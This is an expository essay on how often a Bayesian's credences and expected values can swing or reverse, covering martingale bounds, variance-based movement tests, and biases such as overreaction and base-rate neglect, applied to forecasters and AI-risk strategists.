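Once a Bayesian's credence reaches 0.8, the limit on its chance of falling back to 0.2 is the same whatever evidence brought it there. The limits for successive moves can therefore be multiplied, even if the pieces of evidence are not independent. A credence that starts at 0.2 has a chance of at most (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, of rising to 0.8, falling back to 0.2, and then doing both again. The single-stream movement cutoffs are far more lenient, since even the lowest of them only puts such a record among the most extreme 5%. Denain and Steinhardt put the chance of ten crossings between these two levels at less than one in a million.

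A long enough series of smaller swings is also improbable. A reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* considered someone who expects to go back and forth between 20% and 30%. Each rise has a chance of at most 2/3 and each fall a chance of at most 7/8, so the chance of ten round trips is less than half a percent. A person who expects to spend the next year alternating between two moods about AI is therefore not reasoning as a Bayesian, even if both moods are fairly moderate.

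Davis then asked which levels make repeated swings most likely. Suppose a credence rises by an amount a and falls back again, and m is the midpoint between its low and high points. Multiplying the limits for the rise and the fall gives

$$\frac{(m-\frac{a}{2})(1-m-\frac{a}{2})}{(m+\frac{a}{2})(1-m+\frac{a}{2})} \;=\; \frac{m(1-m)-\frac{a}{2}+\frac{a^2}{4}}{m(1-m)+\frac{a}{2}+\frac{a^2}{4}}$$

The quantity m(1 − m) appears in both the top and the bottom of the last fraction, and the fraction grows as m(1 − m) grows. The best midpoint is therefore one half, where m(1 − m) is largest. There the limit for the round trip is ((1 − a)/(1 + a))². Swings larger than a would only be less likely. For an even number n of alternating swings, each of size at least a, the maximum chance is therefore

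$$\left(\frac{1-a}{1+a}\right)^{n}$$

| Minimum size of each swing | 2 swings | 4 swings | 10 swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

The formula assumes that the direction of the first swing is fixed in advance. If an observer would count a record that began with either a rise or a fall, the chance can be at most twice as large, so the limit for ten swings of 0.2 would be about 0.035. For an odd number of swings, the midpoint that maximizes the chance is no longer one half, because there is an extra rise or an extra fall. For example, the maximum chance of a single rise of size a is 1 − a, which a Bayesian reaches if her belief starts at 1 − a and she might learn that the statement is true.

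Lowering these maximums would require an assumption about the evidence. Davis proves this by describing a process in which every piece of news either moves the credence to its next turning point or settles the question. For swings of 0.5, a reasoner at 0.25 would move to 0.75 with probability 1/3 and otherwise learn that the statement is false. At 0.75, she would return to 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise learn that the statement is true. Each further swing therefore has a chance of exactly 1/3, which matches the formula.

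Weak evidence can produce the same result. If a credence moves in tiny steps until the truth is known, from 0.25 it must reach either 0.75 or 0, and the chance of reaching 0.75 first is again 1/3. If the evidence runs out before the question is settled, as it may for many questions of strategy, large swings are even less likely.

### How to count the swings

An observer who chooses the highest and lowest points after reading a record can find more large swings than the formula allows. Davis words his theorem broadly enough to cover turning points chosen this way, but a small example shows that the limit can then fail. Suppose a credence starts at 0.5 and goes to 1 with probability 1/3 or to 0.25 with probability 2/3. From 0.25 it goes to 0.75 with probability 1/3 and otherwise to 0. This is a proper Bayesian stream, yet it contains a rise of at least 0.5 with probability 5/9, which exceeds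 the supposed maximum probability of 0.5 for one such rise.

The limit does hold if the observer measures the first swing from the starting credence and each later swing from the credence that completed the previous one. Leike and Hutter (2014) count belief changes this way in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*. In the example, only the jump from 0.5 to 1, which has probability 1/3, would count as a rise of 0.5. Before looking at the record, the observer can also choose two fixed levels, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and then count the crossings between them.

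### The average number of crossings

Doob's upcrossing inequality limits the average number of upcrossings, which are swings from a level l or below to a higher level u or above.

A betting argument like Vovk's, with credences as ticket prices, explains the inequality. The bettor buys a ticket whenever the price falls to l or below and sells it when the price reaches u, so each upcrossing earns him at least u − l. If the record ends while he still holds a ticket, he loses at most the amount by which the final credence is below l. He cannot make a profit on average against a Bayesian, so his gains from upcrossings cannot exceed this final loss on average:

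$$\text{expected number of upcrossings} \;\le\; \frac{E[\max(l-p_T,\,0)]}{u-l}$$

Here p_T is the final credence. In a resolving stream that starts at 0.5, p_T is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the numerator is l/2. For levels of 0.2 and 0.8, the limit is 0.1/0.6, or an average of one upcrossing per six streams. Most Bayesians who start undecided will therefore never go from 0.2 to 0.8.

Leike and Hutter show that a Bayesian should expect at most 1/a swings of size a or more, counting swings in both directions. The limit is therefore an average of two swings of at least 0.5, five of at least 0.2 or fifty of at least 0.02. The true average for small swings is often about half this limit, but the rule is easy to remember.

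Leike and Hutter's main result shows how close a martingale can come to the classical limits. They study martingales that can never be negative but have no upper limit, such as the wealth of a gambler who cannot go into debt. The mathematician Lester Dubins had proved that the chance of many upcrossings in such a martingale falls exponentially with their number. Leike and Hutter construct one that starts at 1 and has a high chance of oscillating around 1 forever, with swings that keep shrinking. In one version, the martingale has at least an 80% chance of climbing from about 0.967 to 1.033 three or more times, while Dubins's inequality allows at most 82%, so his limit could be tightened only slightly.

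The swings have to shrink fast enough for their sizes to add up to a finite total. Leike and Hutter prove that if the total is infinite, the martingale has zero probability of making all the required swings. For credences, their upper limit on the probability of many swings is the square root of Davis's, which makes it weaker. Their method uses only the fact that a credence cannot go below 0, while his also uses the fact that it cannot go above 1.

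A credence near one half can also oscillate endlessly in this way. Suppose its successive swings across one half have sizes 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, for a total of 0.04. With the all-or-nothing evidence that Davis describes, a Bayesian has about a 92% chance of making every one of these swings, and so of changing her verdict infinitely many times without making a mistake.

### Why crossing one half is not suspicious

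A credence of one half has no special importance in any of these limits. Strategists notice it because every sign flip crosses it, but a Bayesian whose credence is close to one half can cross it very often.

The reasoner in the earlier example starts with a credence of 0.5, which moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. By Doob's inequality, she can expect at most 0.245/0.02 = 12.25 rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Her actual average equals this bound because her credence never jumps past either level. She can expect the same number of falls from 0.51 to 0.49, so she reverses her judgment 24.5 times on average before she learns the answer.

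Augenblick and Rabin's two politicians, who take turns speaking until one makes a gaffe and loses, produce even more regular reversals. Let φ be the chance of a gaffe on each turn, and let x be the credence that the politician about to speak will win. If he speaks safely, it becomes his rival's turn, and the credence that he will win rises to 1 − x. If he makes a gaffe, it falls to 0. The martingale property then requires

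$$x = (1-\varphi)(1-x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1-\varphi}{2-\varphi}$$

If the chance of a gaffe on each turn is 1 in 1,000, x is 999/1999 and 1 − x is 1000/1999. The chance of a hundred safe turns, and so of a hundred reversals in a row, is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or just over 90%.

This process reaches the maximum that Davis found. Its swings have size a = φ/(2 − φ), so (1 − a)/(1 + a) equals 1 − φ, the chance that the next turn passes without a gaffe. A larger gaffe chance makes the swings bigger and a long run of them less likely. If φ is 1/4, the credence moves between 3/7 and 4/7, or about 0.43 and 0.57. The probability of three reversals in a row is then 27/64, or 42%, so a few swings of this size are unremarkable.

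Small, frequent changes can be just as reasonable when the subject is AI. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changing one's estimate by a percentage point in most weeks is consistent with rational behavior under reasonable assumptions. The movement theorem allows this, since a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 could change her estimate by 0.01 every week for 48 years before her total movement reached its expected value. The post doesn't advise people to aim for weekly changes, and it notes that they often update in larger chunks, partly because they only occasionally work out a new number.

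### Steady revision in one direction

The opposite pattern, a long series of small updates in the same direction, can also look irrational. If a forecaster raises her credence a little every week for a year, an observer may wonder why she did not foresee the total change and make it at once. Yudkowsky has made this complaint about other people's forecasts. In his view, a slightly better Bayesian watches others update slowly in directions she predicted years before, while her own beliefs follow a random walk. He wondered whether Metaculus, a forecasting website, would give saner answers if it asked what its own forecast would be three years later.

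Gregory Lewis, who has defended steady revision, replies that the martingale property allows this. A forecaster who thinks her credence will probably rise slightly has no reason to raise it early, because the small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise, as in the earlier example of a run of successes.

A Bayesian can make many revisions in a row in the same direction. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a single politician has a 50% chance of getting through 100 days without a gaffe. An observer's credence that he will succeed reaches about 0.71 after 50 safe days. She has a 71% chance of making 50 upward revisions in a row, and a 50% chance of making 100.

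Lewis points out that many forecasting questions work like this. For example, the probability that a war will break out before a certain date should usually fall a little with each peaceful day, because less time remains. A forecaster who went straight to zero would be overconfident, since wars sometimes break out near the deadline.

Lewis argues that the pattern is much more general. In January 2022, someone might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If her 60% was well founded, the next piece of evidence would probably favour him too. In his example, favourable evidence would raise her credence to 63% and unfavourable evidence would lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, favourable evidence must be twice as likely as unfavourable evidence. She should therefore think that she will probably become more confident. She should still update when favourable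 evidence arrives, because she was not certain that it would.

This tendency is common but has exceptions. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in a statement and sees a 20% chance that decisive proof of it will turn up tomorrow, which would raise her credence to 1. If no proof turns up, her credence should fall to 0.75. Her credence is therefore 80% likely to fall, even though she thinks the statement is probably true.

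*Predictable updating about AI risk* similarly argues that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, so steadily growing worry is a warning sign. It makes an exception for risks that depend on a likely but uncertain development. For example, a person might see an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable, and put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, which gives 42% overall. She should expect to become more worried with 80% probability, but there is nothing wrong with her present estimate.

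The limit on a single large move also applies to steady revision. A Bayesian's chance of ever climbing from p to q is at most p/q, however many small steps she takes. The politician's observer reaches this limit exactly, since 0.5/0.71 is about 0.71. A Bayesian who starts at 0.05 would climb to 0.5 at most 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore strongest when the total change is large compared with the starting credence, or when a forecaster drifts on question after question without the occasional large reversals a Bayesian would expect.

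A shorter drift is weak evidence of a problem, because Bayesians sometimes produce one too, though probably less often than people who update too slowly. Lewis suggests checking calibration across many questions. Forecasters who update too slowly should tend to become more underconfident with each successive forecast, because they don't fully use the evidence as it accumulates.

He also warns against admiring people just because the consensus keeps moving toward them. Suppose a well-calibrated consensus gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. If nine of the events happen, the consensus will move in her direction nine times out of ten. Her forecasts are still worse because of the one event that did not happen, with an average squared error of 0.098 compared with 0.090 for the consensus.

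## When the expected value changes sign but the probability hardly moves

The limits on large swings apply to credences, but people more often announce a verdict or a decision. A strategist who says her view has flipped may mean that her sign credence crossed one half, so she now thinks harm is more likely than good. She may instead mean that the intervention's expected value crossed zero. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it can be negative even when a good outcome is very likely. Or she may mean only that she would now do something else, perhaps because she has found a better use of her time.

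A ladder about voting in Bostrom's 2014 talk mixes all three. A citizen decides to stay home because her vote is very unlikely to matter. Then she reflects that a president affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding the election makes voting worthwhile. Her estimate of that chance has not changed, but the expected value of voting has risen. Next she reasons that if she judges the candidates no better than the typical voter does, she is as likely to help the wrong one, which puts her sign credence near one half. On a later rung she decides that anyone who has thought this hard about voting must have something more important to do, which changes her action without making her vote worth any less. Bostrom defined a crucial consideration, for a utilitarian, as one that radically changes expected value, so a ladder can have many rungs without a large change in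 any probability.

### A worked example

Suppose an intervention is worth +1 if it goes well and −60 if it goes badly. A strategist first puts the probability of the bad outcome at 0.02 and later lowers it to 0.01.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad outcome | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sign credence | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Expected value | 0.98 − 1.20 = −0.22 | 0.99 − 0.60 = +0.39 |
| Variance | 72.9 | 36.8 |

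The variance is the average squared distance between the outcome's value and the expected value. With two outcomes, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared difference between their values, which here is 61².

Her recommendation reversed because her credence in the bad outcome crossed the break-even point of 1 in 61, about 1.6%. Her sign credence moved by only one percentage point and was never near one half. The evidence needed for this is modest: it only has to be about twice as probable if the intervention will go well as if it will go badly. The expected value changed by 0.61, and the square of that change, 0.37, is about half a percent of the initial variance.

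### Any stream of expected values can be probable

Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further information, we cannot test expected values directly by adding up their squared changes and asking whether the total is too large. For any stream of expected values, however volatile, some set of outcomes and source of evidence would lead a Bayesian to produce exactly that stream with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

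They prove it by building the evidence one step at a time. Suppose the expected value is v and the next entry in the stream is a higher number, v′. Pick a terrible outcome with value L, and let the evidence either raise the expected value to v′ or reveal that the terrible outcome will happen. The martingale property then fixes the chance of the rise:

$$\text{chance of moving up from } v \text{ to } v' = \frac{v-L}{v'-L}$$

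The worse the terrible outcome, the closer this chance is to 1. Similarly, when the alternative to a fall is a wonderful outcome of value H, the chance of a fall from v to v′ is (H − v)/(H − v′).

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of an expected value that jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, the expected value is the credence that the outcome will be 1, and the chance of this many jumps is less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁹. If the outcomes are −1,000 and +1,000, the chance of each jump is about 99.9%, and the chance of all hundred is about 91%.

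The strategist's verdicts are just as ambiguous. Suppose her expected value moves between −0.22 and +0.39 ten times, reversing her recommendation each time. If the possible outcomes are −1,000 and +1,000, a Bayesian could do this with a probability of 99.4%. If they are −60 and +1, a fall from +0.39 to −0.22 doubles the probability of the bad outcome from 0.01 to 0.02, and the limit Davis uses puts a Bayesian's chance of ever making that move at one half at most. The chance of rising back to +0.39 is at most 0.99, so the limit for ten reversals, five in each direction, is about 3%. An observer who knows only that she changed her recommendation ten times cannot tell which set of outcomes she faces, and so cannot conclude that she reasons badly.

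### Variance supplies the missing scale

Augenblick and Rabin's repair is to compare the movement in expected value with the fall in variance. It follows from a standard rule of probability, which splits a person's present variance into the variance she expects to have left after the next piece of evidence and the variance of her next expected value:

$$\text{variance now} = E[\text{variance later}] + E\big[(v'-v)^2\big]$$

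The last term is the expected movement. Moving the other average to the left side shows that expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. The theorem for credences is the special case in which the outcome is worth 0 or 1, since the variance is then p(1 − p).

A test of the intervention illustrates that expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. Suppose the test will either halve the probability of the bad outcome, from 0.02 to 0.01, or reveal that the bad outcome is certain. The martingale property requires the first result to have probability 98/99. The expected value then rises by 0.61 with probability 98/99, or drops by 59.78 to −60 with probability 1/99. Movement is the squared change, so its expected value is about 36.5. The variance falls from 72.9 to 36.8 after the first result and to zero after the second, an expected fall of about 36.5.

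If the true value eventually comes to light, expected movement over the whole stream equals the initial variance, so an observer needs to ask about variance only once, at the start. An observer who knows just the highest and lowest possible values, H and L, can still use a weaker limit:

$$\text{expected movement} \le (H-v_0)(v_0-L)$$

Here v₀ is the starting expected value. If outcomes lie between −1,000 and +1,000, the limit is about a million. Each of the strategist's reversals adds 0.37, so she would need about 2.7 million reversals to reach the limit. Augenblick and Rabin note that extra assumptions about the shape of her beliefs, such as a single peak, would lower it.

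The movement test can be very weak when the variance comes from a rare disaster, even if the variance is correct. With outcomes of +1 and −60, the strategist could reverse herself 196 times before her movement reached its expected total of 72.9, although a Bayesian has at most a 3% chance of making the first ten reversals. The total is so high because it includes the 2% of cases in which the disaster is real and her expected value must fall to −60. If a single announcement revealed the truth, those cases would account for 98% of the expected movement. For risks of this kind, counting how often the small probability doubles and halves is a much better test than adding up squared changes.

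### What to record when rare outcomes decide the answer

Many strategies for reducing catastrophic risk get most of their expected value from unlikely outcomes. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model's placeholder values for a large AI safety project include a 97.3% chance of no effect.

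Suppose the remaining 2.7% consists of a 1.4% chance of a large benefit and a 1.3% chance of an equally large harm. The expected value is positive, but it becomes negative if a tenth of a percentage point of probability moves from the benefit to the harm. The credence that the project does more good than harm then falls from 1.4% to 1.3%. Both figures are far below one half because the project most likely has no effect. If it does have an effect, the probability that the effect is good falls from 52% to 48%. Anyone recording sign credences for a project like this should note whether they are conditional on the project having an effect.

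An observer who knows only the two extreme values and the expected values could not object to a hundred of these reversals, because some Bayesian would make them with a probability of 82%. The probabilities of harm and benefit are far more informative. At every reversal, one of them has to rise from 1.3% to 1.4%, and a Bayesian's chance of ever making such a rise is at most 13/14. The probability that a Bayesian would make fifty reversals is therefore at most 2.5%, and for a hundred it is at most 0.06%.

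A useful record would therefore give, at each date, the probability of each important outcome, including rare ones, and the value the reasoner attaches to it. Each probability then forms its own belief stream on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the stakes. The record should also name the alternative she would otherwise choose, because she would drop an intervention with an expected value of +0.39 if an option worth +0.50 became available. An observer who saw only the changed decision might count it as a reversal in her view of the intervention, even if her estimate of its value had not changed.

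Small probabilities need precise reporting, which is hard. Rounding to the nearest percent would turn both 1.3% and 1.4% into 1% and hide every reversal in the example. If the reasoner's reports vary by even a tenth of a percentage point when she has learned nothing, the recommendation can reverse.

### When the variance is infinite

Some models of the far future give so much weight to extreme outcomes that the variance is infinite. For example, if the probability that a harm exceeds any size x above 1 is 1/x^1.5, the expected harm is 3 but the variance is infinite. If the truth will eventually emerge, the expected movement is also infinite, so no total is suspiciously large. If the variance is still infinite at the end of the record, the reduction in variance is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Augenblick and Rabin avoid these cases by assuming that outcomes are bounded.

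A limit on one side is enough to restore a test. Suppose the intervention can do at most +1 of good, while the possible harm has no limit. The gap between +1 and the expected value is then never negative, so Dubins's inequality applies. As Leike and Hutter state it, the chance that such a quantity rises from a level l to a level u at least k separate times is at most (l/u)ᵏ. The gap is 0.61 when the expected value is +0.39, and 1.22 when it is −0.22. Five separate falls from +0.39 to −0.22 therefore have a chance of at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, however bad the worst outcome might be. A limit on the harm alone would help less here, because with a floor of −60, each rise from −0.22 back to +0.39 could have a 99% chance.

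When neither side has a limit, an observer can still use a result that Donald Burkholder proved in 1973 and David Cox sharpened in 1982. It needs only A, the average size of the outcome when one ignores whether it is good or bad:

$$\text{chance that movement exceeds } \lambda^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{e}\,A}{\lambda}$$

Here e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. *Sharp moment estimates for martingales with uniformly bounded square functions* (2021) credits Cox with finding the best possible constant in this inequality, so it cannot be improved without more information. Because the inequality is so general, it gives a high cutoff. For a single stream of credences, Augenblick and Rabin calculate a cutoff of 1,087 at the 5% level, compared with about 2.07 for their own method, which uses the fact that credences lie between 0 and 1.

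If A is also infinite, the expected value may not exist. The earlier tests still apply to credences in statements such as "the harm will exceed a million lives", so the observer can use those instead.

### When the values change as well

So far the value of each outcome has stayed fixed. But if the strategist revises the value of the bad outcome from −60 to −40, her expected value at a 2% risk rises from −0.22 to +0.18, and her recommendation reverses although no probability has changed.

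Economists had the same difficulty with stock prices. *Excess Volatility Tests* (LeRoy, 2018) explains that early tests found prices moved more than company earnings and dividends could justify, but the tests assumed that investors always discount future money at the same rate. The economist Cochrane objects that such tests only test particular models of discount rates, so failing one does not show that markets are inefficient. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes a strategist's values are constant and infers from her shifting verdicts that she is irrational.

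If the strategist's record lists probabilities and values separately, the observer can pick one set of values before analysing the record and recalculate every expected value with it. Suppose she lowers the probability of the bad outcome from 0.02 to 0.01 but also comes to value that outcome at −100. Her expected value goes from −0.22 to −0.01, and she still opposes the intervention. With her original values it would have been +0.39, so the evidence raised it by 0.61 and the change in values lowered it by 0.40. Only the rise of 0.61 belongs in a test of how she handles evidence.

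The values can also be fixed but unknown. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, study this case with financial options, whose prices depend on both how likely investors think an outcome is and how much they would value money if it happened. They imagine a person whose valuation of a ticket that pays $1 in a given event keeps moving between $0.10 and $0.90. Her credence is unknown, because she may value the dollar more if the event happens. But with two possible outcomes, the odds implied by her valuation are her true odds multiplied by a constant, φ. The implied odds move between 1/9 and 9, so her true odds must also change by a factor of 81, whatever φ is.

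The limits on large moves then apply directly. For a round trip between a low credence p and a high credence q, they multiply to

$$\frac{p}{q}\times\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

This bound is the low odds divided by the high odds, and φ cancels out. Each round trip between $0.10 and $0.90 therefore has at most a 1 in 81 chance, and two round trips have at most a 1 in 6,561 chance.

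If φ keeps moving, say between 2.9 and 3.1, valuations can swing while credences stay still. Augenblick and Lazarus argue that a rational person should rarely see φ go back and forth many times, because she also has expectations about it. They prove that their limits on movement still hold if those expectations form a martingale or tend to fall over time. In simulations of hundreds of processes, greater uncertainty about φ had little or no effect on the excess movement they measured.

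A strategist who is unsure how bad an outcome would be, and who treats each revision as a discovery, should already have allowed for the discoveries she expects. Their argument therefore applies to her, but not to someone whose values simply change. For example, a person may correctly predict that she will care more about the distant future once she has children, but she has no obligation to adopt that concern today.

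## How overreaction and forgotten arguments produce reversals

A strategist's credences can move too much even when her values stay fixed. Overreaction and base-rate neglect both cause this in different ways, and one changes verdicts far more easily than the other.

### Four biases in one formula

Augenblick and Rabin describe these errors and their opposites by adding two exponents to Bayes' rule:

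$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{A} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{B}$$

For a Bayesian, A and B both equal 1. Overreaction means B is above 1, and underreaction means B is below 1. Base-rate neglect means A is below 1, which pulls the old odds toward even. Entrenchment means A is above 1, which pushes the old odds further from even. Augenblick and Rabin call entrenchment confirmation bias.

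Suppose a reasoner correctly gives a statement a credence of 0.2 and then sees one signal that is 80% accurate. The table shows her new credence after each possible signal, the average of these two credences weighted by the signals' true probabilities, and her average excess movement.

| Reasoner | Signal says true | Signal says false | Average | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 |
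| Overreaction (B = 2) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.27 | +0.040 |
| Underreaction (B = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect (A = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.29 | +0.053 |
| Entrenchment (A = 2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.075 |

The person who overreacts moves too far in both directions, but the two errors do not cancel. A signal that agrees with her lowers her credence to 0.02 instead of 0.06, a small error because there is little room left below 0.06. A signal that contradicts her raises it to 0.80 instead of 0.50. On average she therefore moves toward one half, which the movement test detects. Base-rate neglect has the same effect more directly, because it puts both of her new credences too close to one half or beyond it.

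Augenblick and Rabin prove that the signs in the last column hold for any single signal of this kind and any correct starting credence other than 0.5. For a long series of signals and a starting credence of 0.5, their proof covers every degree of overreaction and underreaction, but only strong forms of the other two biases. Their simulations suggest that milder forms produce the same signs on average.

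Overreaction and base-rate neglect affect uncertainty differently. The next table compares a reasoner with each bias to a Bayesian who sees the same long series of signals.

| Bias | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | More | More | Positive |
| Underreaction | Less | Less | Negative |
| Base-rate neglect | More | Less | Positive |
| Strong entrenchment | Less | More | Negative |

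The person who overreacts ends up too sure, and the person who neglects her earlier evidence ends up not sure enough. The last two rows apply once enough signals have arrived, and the entrenchment row applies only if the person also never learns the truth. If she learns it after becoming nearly certain of the wrong answer, the correction is large enough that her total movement exceeds a Bayesian's.

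### How much movement each bias produces

To measure these effects, Augenblick and Rabin simulated reasoners who start at 0.5, see 20 signals, each 75% accurate, and then learn the answer. The table shows normalised excess movement when one exponent changes and the other stays at 1.

| Exponent | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on old odds (A) | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
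| Weight on new evidence (B) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

An overreaction exponent of 1.25 produces 27% too much belief movement. A base-rate neglect exponent of A = 0.75, which is equally far from the Bayesian value of 1, produces 144% too much. Augenblick and Rabin also had each biased reasoner bet against a Bayesian at every step on a ticket worth 1 if the statement was true, at a price halfway between the two reasoners' credences. Over the 20 bets, the reasoner who neglected base rates lost 1.04 on average, and the one who overreacted lost 0.13.

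The difference arises because neglect compounds. Each time a new argument arrives, the reasoner multiplies the weight of every earlier argument by A, so an argument from k steps ago has a weight of Aᵏ. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − A), so she never has more than four arguments' worth of evidence with A = 0.75, or two with A = 0.5. Benjamin and colleagues show that such a person never becomes certain and keeps returning to a strong belief in each side whenever a run of arguments favours it. Her movement grows without limit while her uncertainty stops falling, so a longer simulation would have given a figure higher than 2.44.

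A moderate result is not enough to tell which bias produced it. For example, the normalised figure of 1.2 that Augenblick and Rabin report for geopolitical forecasters could come from an A slightly below 0.95 or a B slightly below 1.2.

### Arguments that alternate

A deliberation ladder alternates arguments for and against. Suppose each argument has a true likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of its side, and a strategist starts with a sign credence of 0.5. The table shows four versions of this strategist over the first four arguments. A strategist who treats a ratio of 1.2 as 3 has a B of about 6, which is severe overreaction.

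| Reasoner | For | Against | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Treats each ratio as 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Halves the weight of earlier arguments (A = 0.5) | 0.545 | 0.477 | 0.534 | 0.472 |
| Both errors | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

With overreaction alone, she returns to exactly 0.5 after hearing the argument against the intervention, because she exaggerates both arguments equally and remembers both. She never comes to think that the intervention is probably harmful. The forgetful reasoner flips every time because the latest argument always outweighs the one before. This happens for any A below 1 when the arguments are equally strong. In this example, forgetting therefore causes the flips, and overreaction makes them large.

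The version of her that both overreacts and forgets ends up swinging between about 0.68 and 0.32. Her total movement passes 0.25 on the third argument, which is the most a Bayesian starting at 0.5 should expect, and passes the single-stream cutoff of 2.07 on the eighteenth. The version that only forgets changes her verdict just as often, but each swing adds less than 0.005 to her movement, and she would need nearly 70 arguments to reach 0.25.

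The order of the arguments is a better way to distinguish overreaction from forgetting. A person who only overreacts will be at 0.5 after three arguments for and three against, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The person who also forgets will be at 0.16 if the three opposing arguments come last and at 0.84 if they come first.

### Evidence that people neglect what they knew

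The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began this research with an experiment published in 1973, which Benjamin and colleagues review. Participants read a short description of a man and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description had been drawn at random from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that it came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Whatever the description suggests, the odds that he is an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group. Across five descriptions, the average answers were 55% in the first group and 50% in the second, so the odds were only 1.2 times as high, which corresponds to an A of roughly 0.1.

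Neglect of this kind can make supporting evidence lower a person's confidence. Suppose a strategist with an A of 0.5 is 90% confident in a policy and hears another weak argument for it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Her old odds of 9 shrink to 3, the argument raises them to 3.6, and her confidence falls to 78%. A strategist who only overreacts would become more confident, so one who becomes less confident after hearing a weak argument for her own position is probably neglecting her earlier reasons.

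Her credence also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she thinks an intervention is equally likely to help or to harm, and then splits harm into two equally likely routes, a political backlash and a race between developers. If she reads something irrelevant and updates with an A of 0.5, the weights of the three possibilities become √0.5, √0.25 and √0.25. Her credence that the intervention helps drops from 0.50 to 0.41 without any evidence against it. Benjamin and colleagues derive this effect from the same formula. Each rung of a deliberation ladder tends to add another specific way for a plan to succeed or fail, so this is a realistic danger for strategists.

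Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found an even more extreme form of neglect in *Fooling Yourself*. Over ten rounds, 379 people at the University of Siena tried to work out which of two possibilities was true, and were paid for accuracy. One group read clues about a series of thefts with two suspects. Another saw coloured balls drawn from one of two urns. In both versions, informative signals had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a quarter of the signals carried no information. These were details that named neither suspect in the story, and white balls in the urn task. A third group read the same story, but in the uninformative rounds they saw a message that there was no new information.

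Participants knew these probabilities, so they should not have changed their estimates after an uninformative signal. Those who read story details did so 76% of the time. Their average change across all such rounds was 0.142, compared with 0.103 for white balls in the urn task and 0.051 for the explicit message. Many went to exactly 0.5, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues found that a rule that includes these resets to 0.5 best described 37% of the people who read story details, 22% of those in the urn task and 9% of those who saw the message.

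In the two-exponent formula, a reset is an A of zero combined with a likelihood ratio of 1. A reset does not change the verdict by itself, but the next argument alone then determines it. After seeing three more clues against one suspect than against the other, a Bayesian in this experiment would put the probability that the first suspect is guilty at 0.77, and a clue pointing the other way would lower it to 0.69. For someone whom an irrelevant detail had first reset to 0.5, the same clue would lower it to 0.40.

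Participants who wrote 0.5 seem to have dropped their earlier opinion, rather than keeping it and using 0.5 to mean "this tells me nothing." In the story group, their answers to the next informative clue were on average 19 percentage points away from what a Bayesian who had kept the old belief would have said, in the direction of a fresh start from 0.5. The screen showed them every previous signal in each round, so they had not lost track of the evidence. A strategist who keeps a list of all the arguments she has read can therefore still make this error if she does not reassess them together.

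Forgetful people may not notice the problem. Benjamin and colleagues assume, without much direct evidence, that a person with base-rate neglect expects to process future information correctly. If so, she keeps paying for one more piece of evidence because she believes it will settle the question, and she never becomes confident enough to act. Cheaper information can leave her worse off because she is more likely to keep buying it.

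### Overreaction to weak signals

Evidence suggests that whether people overreact depends on how strong the signal is. In the first experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 500 people recruited online saw one card from one of two decks and estimated the probability that it came from each. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, and the proportions varied so that a card could be almost uninformative or nearly conclusive. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but they treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong.

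People switched from overreacting to underreacting when signals were 64% accurate, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Most earlier experiments had used stronger signals, and researchers had concluded that people generally react too little. In a second experiment, which had another 500 people and also varied the starting probability, the switch came at 68%. In a third, 500 basketball fans estimated each team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight, but gave last-quarter shots, which are much more informative about the result, less than two thirds of the proper weight.

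Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by uncertainty about strength. A person who knows that news is good, but not how good, will guess something close to the strength of typical news. Her guess is too high for weak news and too low for strong news. If S is the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, they find that on average people perceive a strength of

$$\hat{S} = k\,S^{\beta}$$

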